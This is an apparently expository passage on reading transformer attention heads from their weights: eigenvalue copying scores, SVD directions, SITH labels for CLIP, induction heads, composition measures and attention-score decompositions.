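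Finding the eigenvalues of a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix directly would be very slow. As with the OV matrix alone, reversing the order of multiplication gives a small matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues. Let $A = W_U W_O$ and $B = W_V W_E$, so that $M = AB$. (This $A$ is not the attention pattern.) If $ABv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ isn't zero, multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

$$BA\,(Bv) = \lambda\,(Bv).$$

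$Bv$ can't be zero, because then $ABv$ would be zero too. So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which has only $d_{head}$ rows and columns. The same argument in reverse shows that every nonzero eigenvalue of $BA$ is an eigenvalue of $AB$. For a head of width 64, one can therefore find all the nonzero eigenvalues of $AB$ from a 64 × 64 matrix. The product $W_E W_U$ in the middle is the same for every head, so one needs to compute it only once per model.

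One way to summarise the eigenvalues is the copying score

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 when every nonzero eigenvalue is a positive real number and −1 when every one is a negative real number. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the score is always real. Random matrices have positive and negative eigenvalues about equally often, and many complex ones, so they score near zero. Before computing the score, one should subtract from each column of $W_U$ its mean over the vocabulary. Otherwise a constant added to all the logits could change the eigenvalues without affecting the model's predictions.

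By their eigenvalue measure, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and inspection of the tables agreed. They call this strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show it:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -3 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

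The only nonzero eigenvalue is 2, so the copying score is 1. Yet attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, 3 − 1, so a large positive entry for one token can hide a negative entry for another. Checking the diagonal would reveal this, as would counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Such a count might miss this kind of copying.

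Taking the eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ alone avoids the problem with raw embeddings, but they measure whether the head writes information back along the direction it read it from, not whether it copies tokens. The three-coordinate head described earlier reads the first coordinate and writes to the second, so all its eigenvalues are zero. It would still copy tokens if the embedding stored a token's identity in the first coordinate and the unembedding read it from the second.

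### Negative eigenvalues

A negative eigenvalue of the vocabulary table suggests that attending to some tokens makes those same tokens less likely. A negative eigenvalue of $W_{OV}$ itself could mean that the head deletes information. Ignoring normalisation, if a head attends only to its own position and has an eigenvalue of −1 for some direction, it writes the opposite of what the residual stream contains along that direction, and the two cancel. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mainly to the current token. They suggest that such heads may free up space in the residual stream for later layers, or delete information only under certain conditions, but they didn't test either idea.

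*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that some heads act against copying. It replicates earlier work on whether models output facts learned in training or conflicting claims from the prompt. One prompt says that Australia's official language is Indonesian, then asks the model to complete the same sentence again. GPT-2 usually repeated the falsehood and gave the correct answer to only 412 of 10,000 such prompts. The team then took two heads in GPT-2's last two layers that favour the correct answer and multiplied their attention to the false answer by five, which raised the number of correct answers to 5,032. Multiplying the attention of randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to ten mostly left the false answer in place.

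The two heads might have been picking out falsehoods or suppressing whatever they attended to. To test this, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answer in the prompt with the correct one. If the heads were picking out only falsehoods, boosting their attention should have done little harm. But the share of correct answers fell below 90% at five times the normal attention and below 70% at ten times. This fits a negative copying effect, although the team didn't compute the heads' eigenvalues. Multiplying attention by ten also pushes a head well outside its normal range, since attention weights normally add up to at most one.

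### Projecting write directions into the vocabulary

The copying score treats a head as a single unit, whereas the SVD separates it into pieces. With read directions $v_k$, write directions $u_k$ and strengths $\sigma_k$, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_k \sigma_k \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, v_k \cdot x_j\Big)\, u_k .$$

Each piece always writes along the same line, and the text determines only how much it writes and with which sign. Multiplying $W_U$ by $u_k$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The piece promotes the highest-scoring tokens when the amount in brackets is positive and the lowest-scoring tokens when it is negative, so both matter equally. This method doesn't use $W_E$, so it requires no assumptions about the head's inputs.

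Campregher and colleagues took this technique from a 2022 post by Beren Millidge and Sid Black and applied it to several heads in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The head that most strongly promoted the correct answer gave lists of words about places and languages, and its influence on the model's answers was largely limited to questions about those subjects. The lists matched behaviour less well for another head, which affected questions about organisations but gave words about food, clothing and hobbies. The head that most strongly promoted the false answer gave little beyond grammatical tokens.

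The formula printed by Campregher and colleagues projects the matrix $V$ from the SVD into the vocabulary. For $W_O W_V$ acting on column vectors, $V$ contains the read directions, so the resulting token lists would show what a head reads, not what it writes. If they instead took the SVD of the row-convention product used by TransformerLens, the library they worked with, $V$ would contain the write directions, and the lists would show what the head writes.

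The vocabulary is also less suited to interpreting heads in early layers. The unembedding reads the residual stream after the last layer, while an early head may write mostly for later heads and MLPs. A head that writes the identity of the previous token into each position can be essential to an induction head without promoting any sensible next token. *Legible-by-Construction* gives an example from an ordinary 12-layer model that completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Two MLP units had readable outputs, one promoting superlatives and the other negative words. The attention heads' outputs projected to incoherent lists in which "worst" ranked below 44,000th. An unreadable list is therefore weak evidence about what a head does, because the head may write in a form that only later layers use.

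A readable list can mislead too, because a singular direction need not correspond to one function. Write directions are always perpendicular to each other, but the features a model has learned need not be. The decomposition also isn't unique when two pieces are equally strong. Suppose a head carries "red" along one pair of directions and "green" along another, with the same strength. Then

$$u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T = \tfrac12 (u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2)^T + \tfrac12 (u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2)^T .$$

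Both sides are valid decompositions of the same matrix, once the vectors on the right are scaled to unit length. The left side gives one direction for each colour, while the right side gives a mixture of the two colours and a contrast between them. When two singular values are close but not equal, the directions are unique, but a small change in the weights can rotate them by a large angle. It is then safer to interpret the plane that the two directions span than either direction alone.

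### SITH: explaining directions with phrases

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest attempt to read every direction in a set of heads. Its method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), applies to CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and captions into vectors in a shared space, where an image is close to a matching description. The image network is a transformer that works on patches of the image instead of words. A projection matrix maps its final vector into the shared space. This matrix plays the role of the unembedding in a language model, but one can compare the result with any phrase, not only with single tokens.

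The version Gentile and colleagues studied in most detail, ViT-L/14, has 24 layers of 16 heads, each of width 64. They folded the normalisation into the weights and decomposed the OV matrix of every head in the last four layers, which gives 4,096 write directions. They projected each direction into the shared space and compared it with about 1.35 million phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts.

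The simplest way to label a direction is to list the phrases closest to it. The trouble is that the closest phrases tend to be near-synonyms. If a direction stands for a red apple and the database has only "red" and "apple", the list may fill up with shades of red and never mention fruit. SITH instead tries to rebuild the direction as a sum of a few phrases with positive weights. It picks one phrase at a time, and after each choice it refits all the weights and computes the residual $r$, the part of the direction that the chosen phrases don't yet account for. A standard method of this kind would next choose the phrase most similar to $r$. That gives accurate reconstructions, but the phrases often have little to do with one another. SITH therefore scores each candidate phrase $\gamma$ by

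$$\mathrm{score}(\gamma) = r \cdot \gamma \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \gamma \cdot s ,$$

where $S$ is the set of phrases chosen so far. The first term rewards a phrase for explaining what is missing, and the second rewards it for resembling the phrases already in the set. The constant $\lambda$, which has nothing to do with eigenvalues here, sets the balance between them. For their examples and edits, Gentile and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.3$ and five phrases per direction. The first choice has no earlier phrases to resemble, so it depends on similarity to the direction alone.

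For the strongest direction of head 8 in the last layer, the method gives:

| Phrase | Weight |
|---|---|
| pink red | 0.314 |
| red telephone | 0.157 |
| red and white factors | 0.150 |
| scarlet reds | 0.147 |
| red background | 0.137 |

The direction plainly relates to red. The head's next two write directions relate to purple and blue, so the whole head seems to handle colour. Another head in the same layer handles materials, and a third handles letters, apparently because the network can read watermarks. Gentile and colleagues also found colour heads in a smaller and a larger version of CLIP.

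The read directions are more puzzling. The piece that writes red reads something yellowish, and the piece that writes purple reads orange. The arbitrary sign of singular vectors may explain part of this, because the second piece equally reads the opposite of orange and writes the opposite of purple. SITH allows only positive weights, so its phrases describe only one end of each line, but the head can write towards either end.

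### How far to trust the labels

To check their labels, Gentile and colleagues measured how closely the weighted phrases reproduced each direction, and asked GPT-5-mini to rate from 1 to 5 how well the phrases fitted together. SITH balanced the two better than either listing the closest phrases or using the standard reconstruction method. When they replaced the last layer's write directions with versions rebuilt from phrases, CLIP's accuracy on several image classification tests barely changed. This suggests that the phrases retain most of the information needed for those tests, although no method reproduced every direction exactly, even with 50 phrases.

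The coherence ratings are weaker evidence, because the scoring rule rewards phrases that resemble one another. If a direction combined two unrelated functions, the rule would favour adding more phrases about the first over introducing the second, which would raise the rating. Some mixtures are still visible. One write direction in the materials head includes "comforting drink", "steel wines" and "stainless iron", and Gentile and colleagues label it "steel + drink". They describe another, which combines mugs, jackets and wrists, as miscellaneous objects.

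They also retrieved the images whose vectors at that layer lay closest to each direction, and used a multimodal model to score how well the images matched the labels. The match was good across all four layers and best in the last. This supports the labels as descriptions of directions in the residual stream, but it doesn't show that the head wrote the information there, since another head or an MLP can also make an image's vector point along a direction.

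A large singular value doesn't settle that question either, because the strength $\sigma_k$ multiplies the input's projection onto the read direction in the formula for the head's output. A piece with strength 10 and a typical projection of 0.01 writes 0.1, while a piece with strength 1 and a typical projection of 2 writes 2. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that a direction's contribution depends on the inputs and on the attention they receive. Ranking by strength alone can therefore give first place to a direction that real images almost never activate.

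The labels get worse in earlier layers, even within the last four. Gentile and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may represent simpler visual features than the concepts in their database, and that the final projection matrix suits the residual stream better at the end of the network than earlier on. Read directions also gave slightly less accurate reconstructions than write directions, which would fit the second explanation.

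Gentile and colleagues' method, which they call data-free, finds the directions without images but uses image data to label them. Image and text vectors sit in different regions of CLIP's shared space, and the method corrects for this by subtracting an average computed over a dataset of about 12 million images.

### Deleting directions to change behaviour

A stronger test uses the labels to decide which parts of the model to change. Waterbirds is a set of images in which birds often appear against the wrong background, such as a water bird on land. A model that relies on the background to recognise the bird will do badly on those images. Gentile and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to rate how strongly each direction's phrases related to backgrounds or locations, then set the singular value to zero for every direction that scored 3 or more out of 5, without retraining the model.

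| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random directions deleted | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads deleted (TextSpan) | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions deleted (SITH) | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst, rose by nearly 23 percentage points. Deleting the same number of directions at random, averaged over five runs, made both figures slightly worse, so the improvement depended on which directions were deleted. At least some of the labelled directions must have been active on these images, because deleting a direction that no input uses would change nothing. The result supports the labels as a group, but it can't show that any particular label is right. Testing whether deleting single directions has the predicted effect in a language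 model takes separate experiments.

TextSpan, an earlier method, labels whole heads using their outputs on a large set of images. In the table, deleting the heads it identifies gives most of the same improvement. Working with individual directions adds 0.9 points overall and 2.6 points for the worst group.

Two other edits had much smaller effects. To make CLIP less likely to retrieve violent or sexual material, Gentile and colleagues deleted the directions most related to it and reversed those that were moderately related. For unsafe queries, the share of searches that found the matching safe item among the top ten results rose from 29.3% to 29.5% with text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% with image queries. Safe-CLIP, which was trained for this purpose from a different CLIP model, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. They also strengthened directions relevant to a classification task and weakened the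 rest, which raised accuracy on three datasets by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Waterbirds may have been an unusually favourable case, because the unwanted information was a broad and easily named category.

### Training heads with legible values

Instead of interpreting a finished head, one can design it to be easier to read. *Legible-by-Construction* proposes passing each head's value vector through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

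$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_V x_j).$$

Each coordinate of the value then works as a detector that is near 1 when some feature is present at a token and near 0 when it is absent. The change adds no parameters. One training penalty pushes detectors to stay off most of the time, and another pushes values away from the middle of the range. A variant combines pairs of detectors with the logical operations "A and B" and "A and not B".

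In the paper's first design, Oskin instead made the head's output readable by tying it to the token embeddings. The heads learned to produce the same output regardless of context, matching how common each token is in general. This easily reduced the training loss, but such a head detects nothing. The later designs therefore leave $W_O$ unconstrained.

With only the first penalty, between 44% and 62% of the coordinates varied with context and were clearly on or off for most tokens. One of these coordinates responded to words such as "body", "mind" and "love", and another to words for people. About half of them were easy to name, and the others responded to unrelated things.

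The loss in performance is clearest on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. An ordinary model with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 109.4. With a sigmoid on every head, perplexity rose to 146.2–209.6, depending on the penalties, and accuracy fell from 25.4% to 21.4–23.1%. With a sigmoid on only half the heads, the best setting roughly matched the ordinary model, but training broke down for some mixtures of the two kinds of head. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, and these runs don't show how this loss would change in a larger model.

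The design also loses the OV matrix. Because the sigmoid sits between $W_V$ and $W_O$, the two no longer combine into a single linear map, so the eigenvalue test and the SVD of the product no longer apply. The detectors make it easier to see what a head picks up, but a researcher still has to interpret the columns of $W_O$ to find out what the head writes.

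## Reading what a head attends to

A head's QK matrix is harder to read than its OV matrix because it takes two inputs, the vectors of the attending token and of a token it could attend to. Each score also matters only relative to the scores of the other tokens it could attend to. In the first layer, where a head's inputs are token embeddings, the weights alone can show which tokens the head tends to attend to. In later layers, a head's scores may depend mostly on the outputs of earlier heads, so one has to read its QK matrix together with those heads' OV matrices or with vectors recorded while the model processes real text.

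### A table of preferences

Multiplying the QK matrix by the embedding on both sides gives

$$S = W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_E ,$$

a table with one row for each attending token and one column for each candidate. Each entry is a score before the softmax, leaving out position and the constant $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. Elhage and colleagues read this table alongside the OV table for their one-layer models. They found that copying heads attend only to tokens that could plausibly come next, so the heads copy a word mostly into places where it would fit.

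Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. If one row contains the scores 10, 9 and 9, and another contains 3, 0 and 0, the softmax gives the 10 a weight of 0.58 and the 3 a weight of 0.91. Elhage and colleagues note that there is no clear right way to put different rows on a common scale. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out another difficulty with columns. Each attending token divides a total weight of one among the candidates, so the attention a candidate receives is a sum over many separate softmaxes. A candidate receives a lot of attention overall only if it scores higher than the other candidates in many rows.

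The SVD turns the QK matrix into a list of paired directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$. A pair raises the score when the attending token's projection onto $u_k$ and the candidate's projection onto $v_k$ have the same sign, and lowers it when the signs differ. Projecting $u_k$ and $v_k$ onto the embeddings gives a ranked list of attending tokens and a ranked list of candidates. If the attending tokens ran from plural verbs at the top to singular verbs at the bottom, and the candidates from plural nouns to singular nouns, the pair would raise attention from plural verbs to plural nouns and from singular verbs to singular nouns, and lower it when one was singular and the other plural. Reading only the top of each list would miss the match between singular verbs and singular nouns.

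### What the softmax ignores

Adding the same number $c$ to every score in a row doesn't change the attention weights, because $e^c$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_l e^{s_l + c}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}} .$$

Some of what a QK matrix computes therefore never affects attention. If $m$ is the average of the candidates' vectors and $d_j = x_j - m$, then

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = x_i^T W_{QK}\, m + x_i^T W_{QK}\, d_j ,$$

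and the term containing $m$ is the same for every candidate. *WildCat* (2026), which describes a faster way to compute attention, uses this fact to subtract the mean key from every key before approximating them. With rotary positions, one has to subtract the mean after the rotation.

Subtracting each row's mean removes the part of the table that the softmax cancels. The two rows in the example become 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 and 2, −1, −1, which shows that the second row has the stronger preference. Centring should come before taking an SVD of the table, because otherwise a large singular value could come entirely from the cancelled part. The centred table is still a product of two thin factors, $W_Q W_E$ transposed and $W_K W_E$ with its mean column subtracted, so the SVD doesn't require multiplying it out. Its singular vectors are weightings of tokens, not directions in the residual stream.

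The attending side does not need this correction. A component shared by all attending tokens acts like a query bias, so subtracting it would remove real differences between the candidates' attention scores.

For a single text, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, use a quantity called relative attention. With $n$ candidates and scores $s_j$, it is

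$$\tilde{s}_j = s_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{l \neq j} s_l ,$$

the score of one candidate minus the average score of the others. Whenever a candidate receives more than $1/n$ of the attention, its relative attention is positive. The reverse doesn't hold. With scores of 2, 5 and −10, the first candidate has a relative attention of 4.5 but a weight of only 0.05, because a single strong competitor takes nearly everything.

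### A model that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with one head and no MLP, and both $d_{model}$ and $d_{head}$ are 32. Each number is a token, and the model gives its answer at the last position. The models' average accuracy was 0.9992.

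The head's input is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so its scores split into a part that depends on the candidate's number and a part that depends on the candidate's position. Gross and colleagues expanded the number part into a 64 × 64 table and computed its SVD. The largest singular value was about 7,800 and the next about 13, so a single matched pair of singular vectors describes nearly the whole table. On the attending side, every number has almost the same weight, about 1/8, so this part of the score barely depends on which number is attending. On the candidate side, the weight rises with the number. Increasing the number by one raises the score, after division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, by 1.236 on average, which multiplies the attention by $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$.

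The OV table's diagonal entries, which give each number's effect on its own logit, exceed the other entries by 21.7 on average, so the head copies the numbers it attends to. In a difficult case, a 50 with three 49s, the average values give the 50 $3.44/(3.44+3) \approx 0.534$ of the attention, and the 49s share the remaining 0.466. If all the off-diagonal entries were equal, the logit for "50" would exceed the logit for "49" by about $(0.534 - 0.466) \times 21.7 \approx 1.5$. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one random sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers from 0 to 6.

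The positional part of the scores is small, with entries averaging 0.31 on the same scale. When Gross and colleagues set it to zero, average accuracy was 0.9993, practically the same as before. This is good evidence that the head ignores the order of the numbers, as it should in this task.

They then tried to use this reading to prove that each model reaches some minimum accuracy. Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A proof that treats the QK and OV parts separately takes about $2^{25}$ and guarantees an average accuracy of 0.953. A shorter proof that also uses the low-rank form of the QK table guarantees only 0.675. The guarantee falls because the proof has to allow for the most harmful combination of all the small leftover terms, which doesn't occur in practice. The single matched pair therefore describes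 these models' behavior accurately, but isn't enough on its own to rule out errors.

### How one head's output reaches another's scores

In a model with more than one layer, a head after the first layer reads vectors that earlier heads have changed. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three forms. In Q-composition, an earlier head changes the query by writing into the attending token's vector. In K-composition, it changes the key by writing into a candidate token's vector. In V-composition, it changes what the later head moves.

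The formulas follow from substituting one head into the other. Let a first-layer head have attention pattern $A$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{1}$, and let a second-layer head have QK matrix $W_{QK}^{2}$. Leaving out normalisation, MLPs and other heads, the vector at position $i$ after the first layer is

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_k A_{ik}\, W_{OV}^{1}\, x_k .$$

The second-layer score $y_i^T W_{QK}^{2}\, y_j$ expands to

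$$x_i^T W_{QK}^{2}\, x_j \;+\; \sum_k A_{ik}\, x_k^T \big(W_{OV}^{1\,T} W_{QK}^{2}\big)\, x_j \;+\; \sum_l A_{jl}\, x_i^T \big(W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\big)\, x_l \;+\; \sum_{k,l} A_{ik} A_{jl}\, x_k^T \big(W_{OV}^{1\,T} W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\big)\, x_l .$$

The product $W_{OV}^{1\,T} W_{QK}^{2}$ gives the effect of Q-composition, and $W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}$ that of K-composition. The last sum combines them. Each product has rank at most $d_{head}$, and we can put embeddings on both sides and read it as a table, as with a single QK matrix. A layer with several heads adds such terms for each head, and the last sum has a term for each pair of heads.

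V-composition is simpler because no softmax comes between the two value paths. The pair acts like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head, with OV matrix $W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}$ and attention pattern $A^{2} A^{1}$. In the two-layer model they studied, removing all such terms had little effect, although they suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

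### Induction heads

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A two-layer model can do the same kind of thing with two heads connected by K-composition:

1. A first-layer head attends from every token to the token before it. At "Sally", it writes $W_{OV}^{1}\, x_{\text{Aunt}}$ into the residual stream.
2. At the second "Aunt", the second-layer head scores each candidate $j$. The K-composition term is $x_{\text{Aunt}}^T\, W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\, x_{j-1}$, which compares "Aunt" with the token before the candidate. If the product gives a high score to identical tokens, "Sally" scores highest.
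3. The second-layer head attends to "Sally", and its OV matrix copies the name by raising its logit.

The second-layer head is called an induction head. Its QK matrix is almost impossible to read alone, as an idealised case shows. Suppose the residual stream has two halves, and the embedding stores a token's identity in the upper half and leaves the lower half empty. The first-layer head copies the previous token's identity into the lower half, and the induction head compares the attending token's upper half with the candidate's lower half:

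$$W_{OV}^{1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{2} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1} = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The product matches every token with itself. The induction head's own vocabulary table, $W_E^T W_{QK}^{2} W_E$, doesn't show this because it is zero everywhere.

If this account is right, the product with embeddings attached should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and so should the induction head's OV table. Elhage and colleagues found that all the induction heads in their two-layer model were at the positive extreme on both measures. They had picked these heads for their large K-composition, but this doesn't explain the result, because a large product could also have had negative eigenvalues. The heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually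 go together doesn't help. When the current token hasn't occurred before, they attend to the first token in the text and have little effect.

Real induction heads can use more than this minimal circuit. After fixing a software error that affected their diagram of head interactions, Elhage and colleagues found that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

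### Measuring which heads are connected

GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, too many to examine one by one. The Composition Score described earlier can rank them, but it weights each overlap by the singular values, so a few strong directions can determine the score.

Yamagiwa and colleagues propose the projection kernel, the measure whose rankings barely changed when they folded the weights. It compares only the subspaces. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning everything the earlier head can write, which is the column space of its $W_O$. Let $U'$ do the same for everything the later head can read through its $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$. Then

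$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^T U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{head}} \cos^2\theta_k ,$$

where $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, $\theta_2$ is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. The result is zero if the subspaces are perpendicular and $d_{head}$ if they are identical. If they share some dimensions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, it counts the shared dimensions. For random subspaces of GPT-2 Small's size, their formula gives an average of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ and a standard deviation of about 0.11. They warn against using this as a significance test, because the scores of real weights have a different spread even for pairings that look nearly random.

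In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel for key inputs was high for exactly two pairs of heads, each linking one of the two main previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The Composition Score was high for only one of these pairs and was also relatively high for many others.

A larger test used indirect object identification, or IOI, a task in which a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Other researchers had worked out which heads GPT-2 Small uses for this. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads and measured how early the heads with known roles appeared, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The averages over query, key and value inputs were:

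| Model | Projection kernel | Composition Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 |

In GPT-2 Small, 36 of the 144 heads had known roles, so a random ranking should score about 0.25. The Composition Score does barely better. The projection kernel does clearly better, but is far from perfect. For value inputs in GPT-2 Small, it scored only 0.289, while two general-purpose similarity measures scored above 0.4. Some connections found by earlier experiments also have low projection kernels. The heads without known roles count as errors in this test, although they may be important in other tasks.

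The projection kernel is stable because it discards information. It gives a direction that a head barely uses as much weight as the head's strongest one. It also can't show how the later head uses what it reads, because multiplying $W_K$ on the left by an invertible matrix, without adjusting $W_Q$, changes the QK matrix but not the subspace. A pair that matches each token with itself could therefore have the same score as one that matches it with something unrelated. The kernel is best for finding candidate pairs, whose products one can then examine.

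### Splitting a score into singular directions

One can explain why a head attended to a particular token in a text by splitting the score over the head's matched pairs of singular directions and seeing which pairs contribute most. This is informative only if individual singular directions are meaningful. Franco and colleagues studied when singular directions should align with features, the directions a model uses to represent concepts.

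They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, together with a head that had to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the attending vector and another in the candidate. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, and its singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. They also proved a more general result. Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are all the features that can occur in the attending vector, and $x_1$ the one that matters to the head. Under the toy model's assumptions, the trained QK matrix has rank one and its attending-side direction is proportional to

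$$(X X^T)^{-1} x_1 ,$$

with the same form on the candidate side. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^T$ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points exactly along $x_1$. Otherwise, the inverse reduces the components along which many features lie, and the singular vector differs from the feature. When Franco and colleagues made the toy features about as uneven as they estimated GPT-2's to be, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75. Alignment also occurred when the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features at once. If a head has more features to respond to than dimensions, some of them have to share a singular pair.

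Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If singular directions match features, and only a few features matter for a given pair of tokens, then a few singular pairs should account for the relative attention. In Pythia-160M, for heads involved in IOI, one to four pairs were typically enough by the end of training. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few pairs, so a few large singular values can't explain the result.

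The largest contributions often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values. Reading only the pairs with a QK matrix's largest singular values can therefore miss those that determine where the head attends. However, the count of one to four somewhat understates how many terms matter, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total. For example, contributions of 3, −1, −1 and 1 total 2, so the count is one because the 3 alone exceeds the total, even though the other terms also affect the result.

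ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* from the same research group, also splits each singular direction by source. The attending token's vector is a sum of outputs $o_m$ from the embedding and every earlier head and MLP, so the score is

$$\sum_m \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot o_m)(v_k \cdot x_j) .$$

For a head in GPT-2 Small's tenth layer, this gives about 7,500 combinations of source and direction. ACC++ estimates how much each affects the attention weight, removes the one with the largest estimate, recomputes the weight, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. It does the same for the candidate side. The removed combinations, called signals, identify earlier components whose attention needs explaining. ACC++ works backwards from these components until it has a circuit for the whole prompt.

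An earlier version of the method used a linear approximation of the scores to judge removals. ACC++ recalculates the softmax, so a signal that raises all candidates' scores equally doesn't count. On IOI prompts, this change and the finer division into signals reduced the average circuit from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 Small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Most signals used a single singular direction.

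To check whether the signals mean anything, the researchers had a language model describe each one from the texts where it was strongest. Another model then judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. It judged that the description did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Because the method works on one prompt at a time, the researchers could also see that GPT-2 Small uses different circuits for IOI depending on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's circuits depend more on small changes in wording. An explanation of a head based on one template may therefore not hold for another template of the same task.

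The step-by-step removal may not find the smallest set of signals, and the threshold applies to one head's attention, not to the model's answer. Still, removing signals on IOI prompts often changed the model's performance, even though it barely changed the residual stream.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Singular directions come from the head, while the alternative is to start with features found independently of it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If feature $a$ has direction $w_a$ and strength $f_a(i)$ at position $i$, the score becomes

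$$\sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; w_a^T\, W_{QK}\, w_b ,$$

plus terms for a constant vector and for the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Sorting the terms by size gives a list of feature pairs, each with a description on both sides.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" from these heads' attention scores, without changing what the heads would move. They did this for between 3% and 10% of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The heads that carried "Aunt" forward to "Sally" also depended on content, because features for a first name interacted with features for a title before a name. In the minimal circuit, by contrast, the first-layer head attends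 to the previous token whatever it is.

Another example connects features back to the weights. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two agree, and another set does so if they disagree. Changing the colour features from yellow to red in the inputs to these heads' queries reversed their behaviour and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues noticed that the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for the heads that respond to agreement and mostly negative for those that respond to disagreement. This fits the heads' behaviour, because a vector along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue gets a positive score with itself.

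The method splits a raw score, so it doesn't directly explain why a head attends to one candidate more than another. A large term may be the same for every candidate, in which case the softmax cancels it, and the decisive term may be a negative one that lowers a competitor's score. Subtracting the mean key before the split would remove the shared terms, but a researcher would still have to look at the competitors.

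*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) applied feature pairs to individual heads across many texts. One head performs a looser form of induction in poetry. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because a feature for the vowel sound interacts with a feature for a line break following that sound. Its OV matrix then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head's would, so only the QK matrix makes the induction looser.

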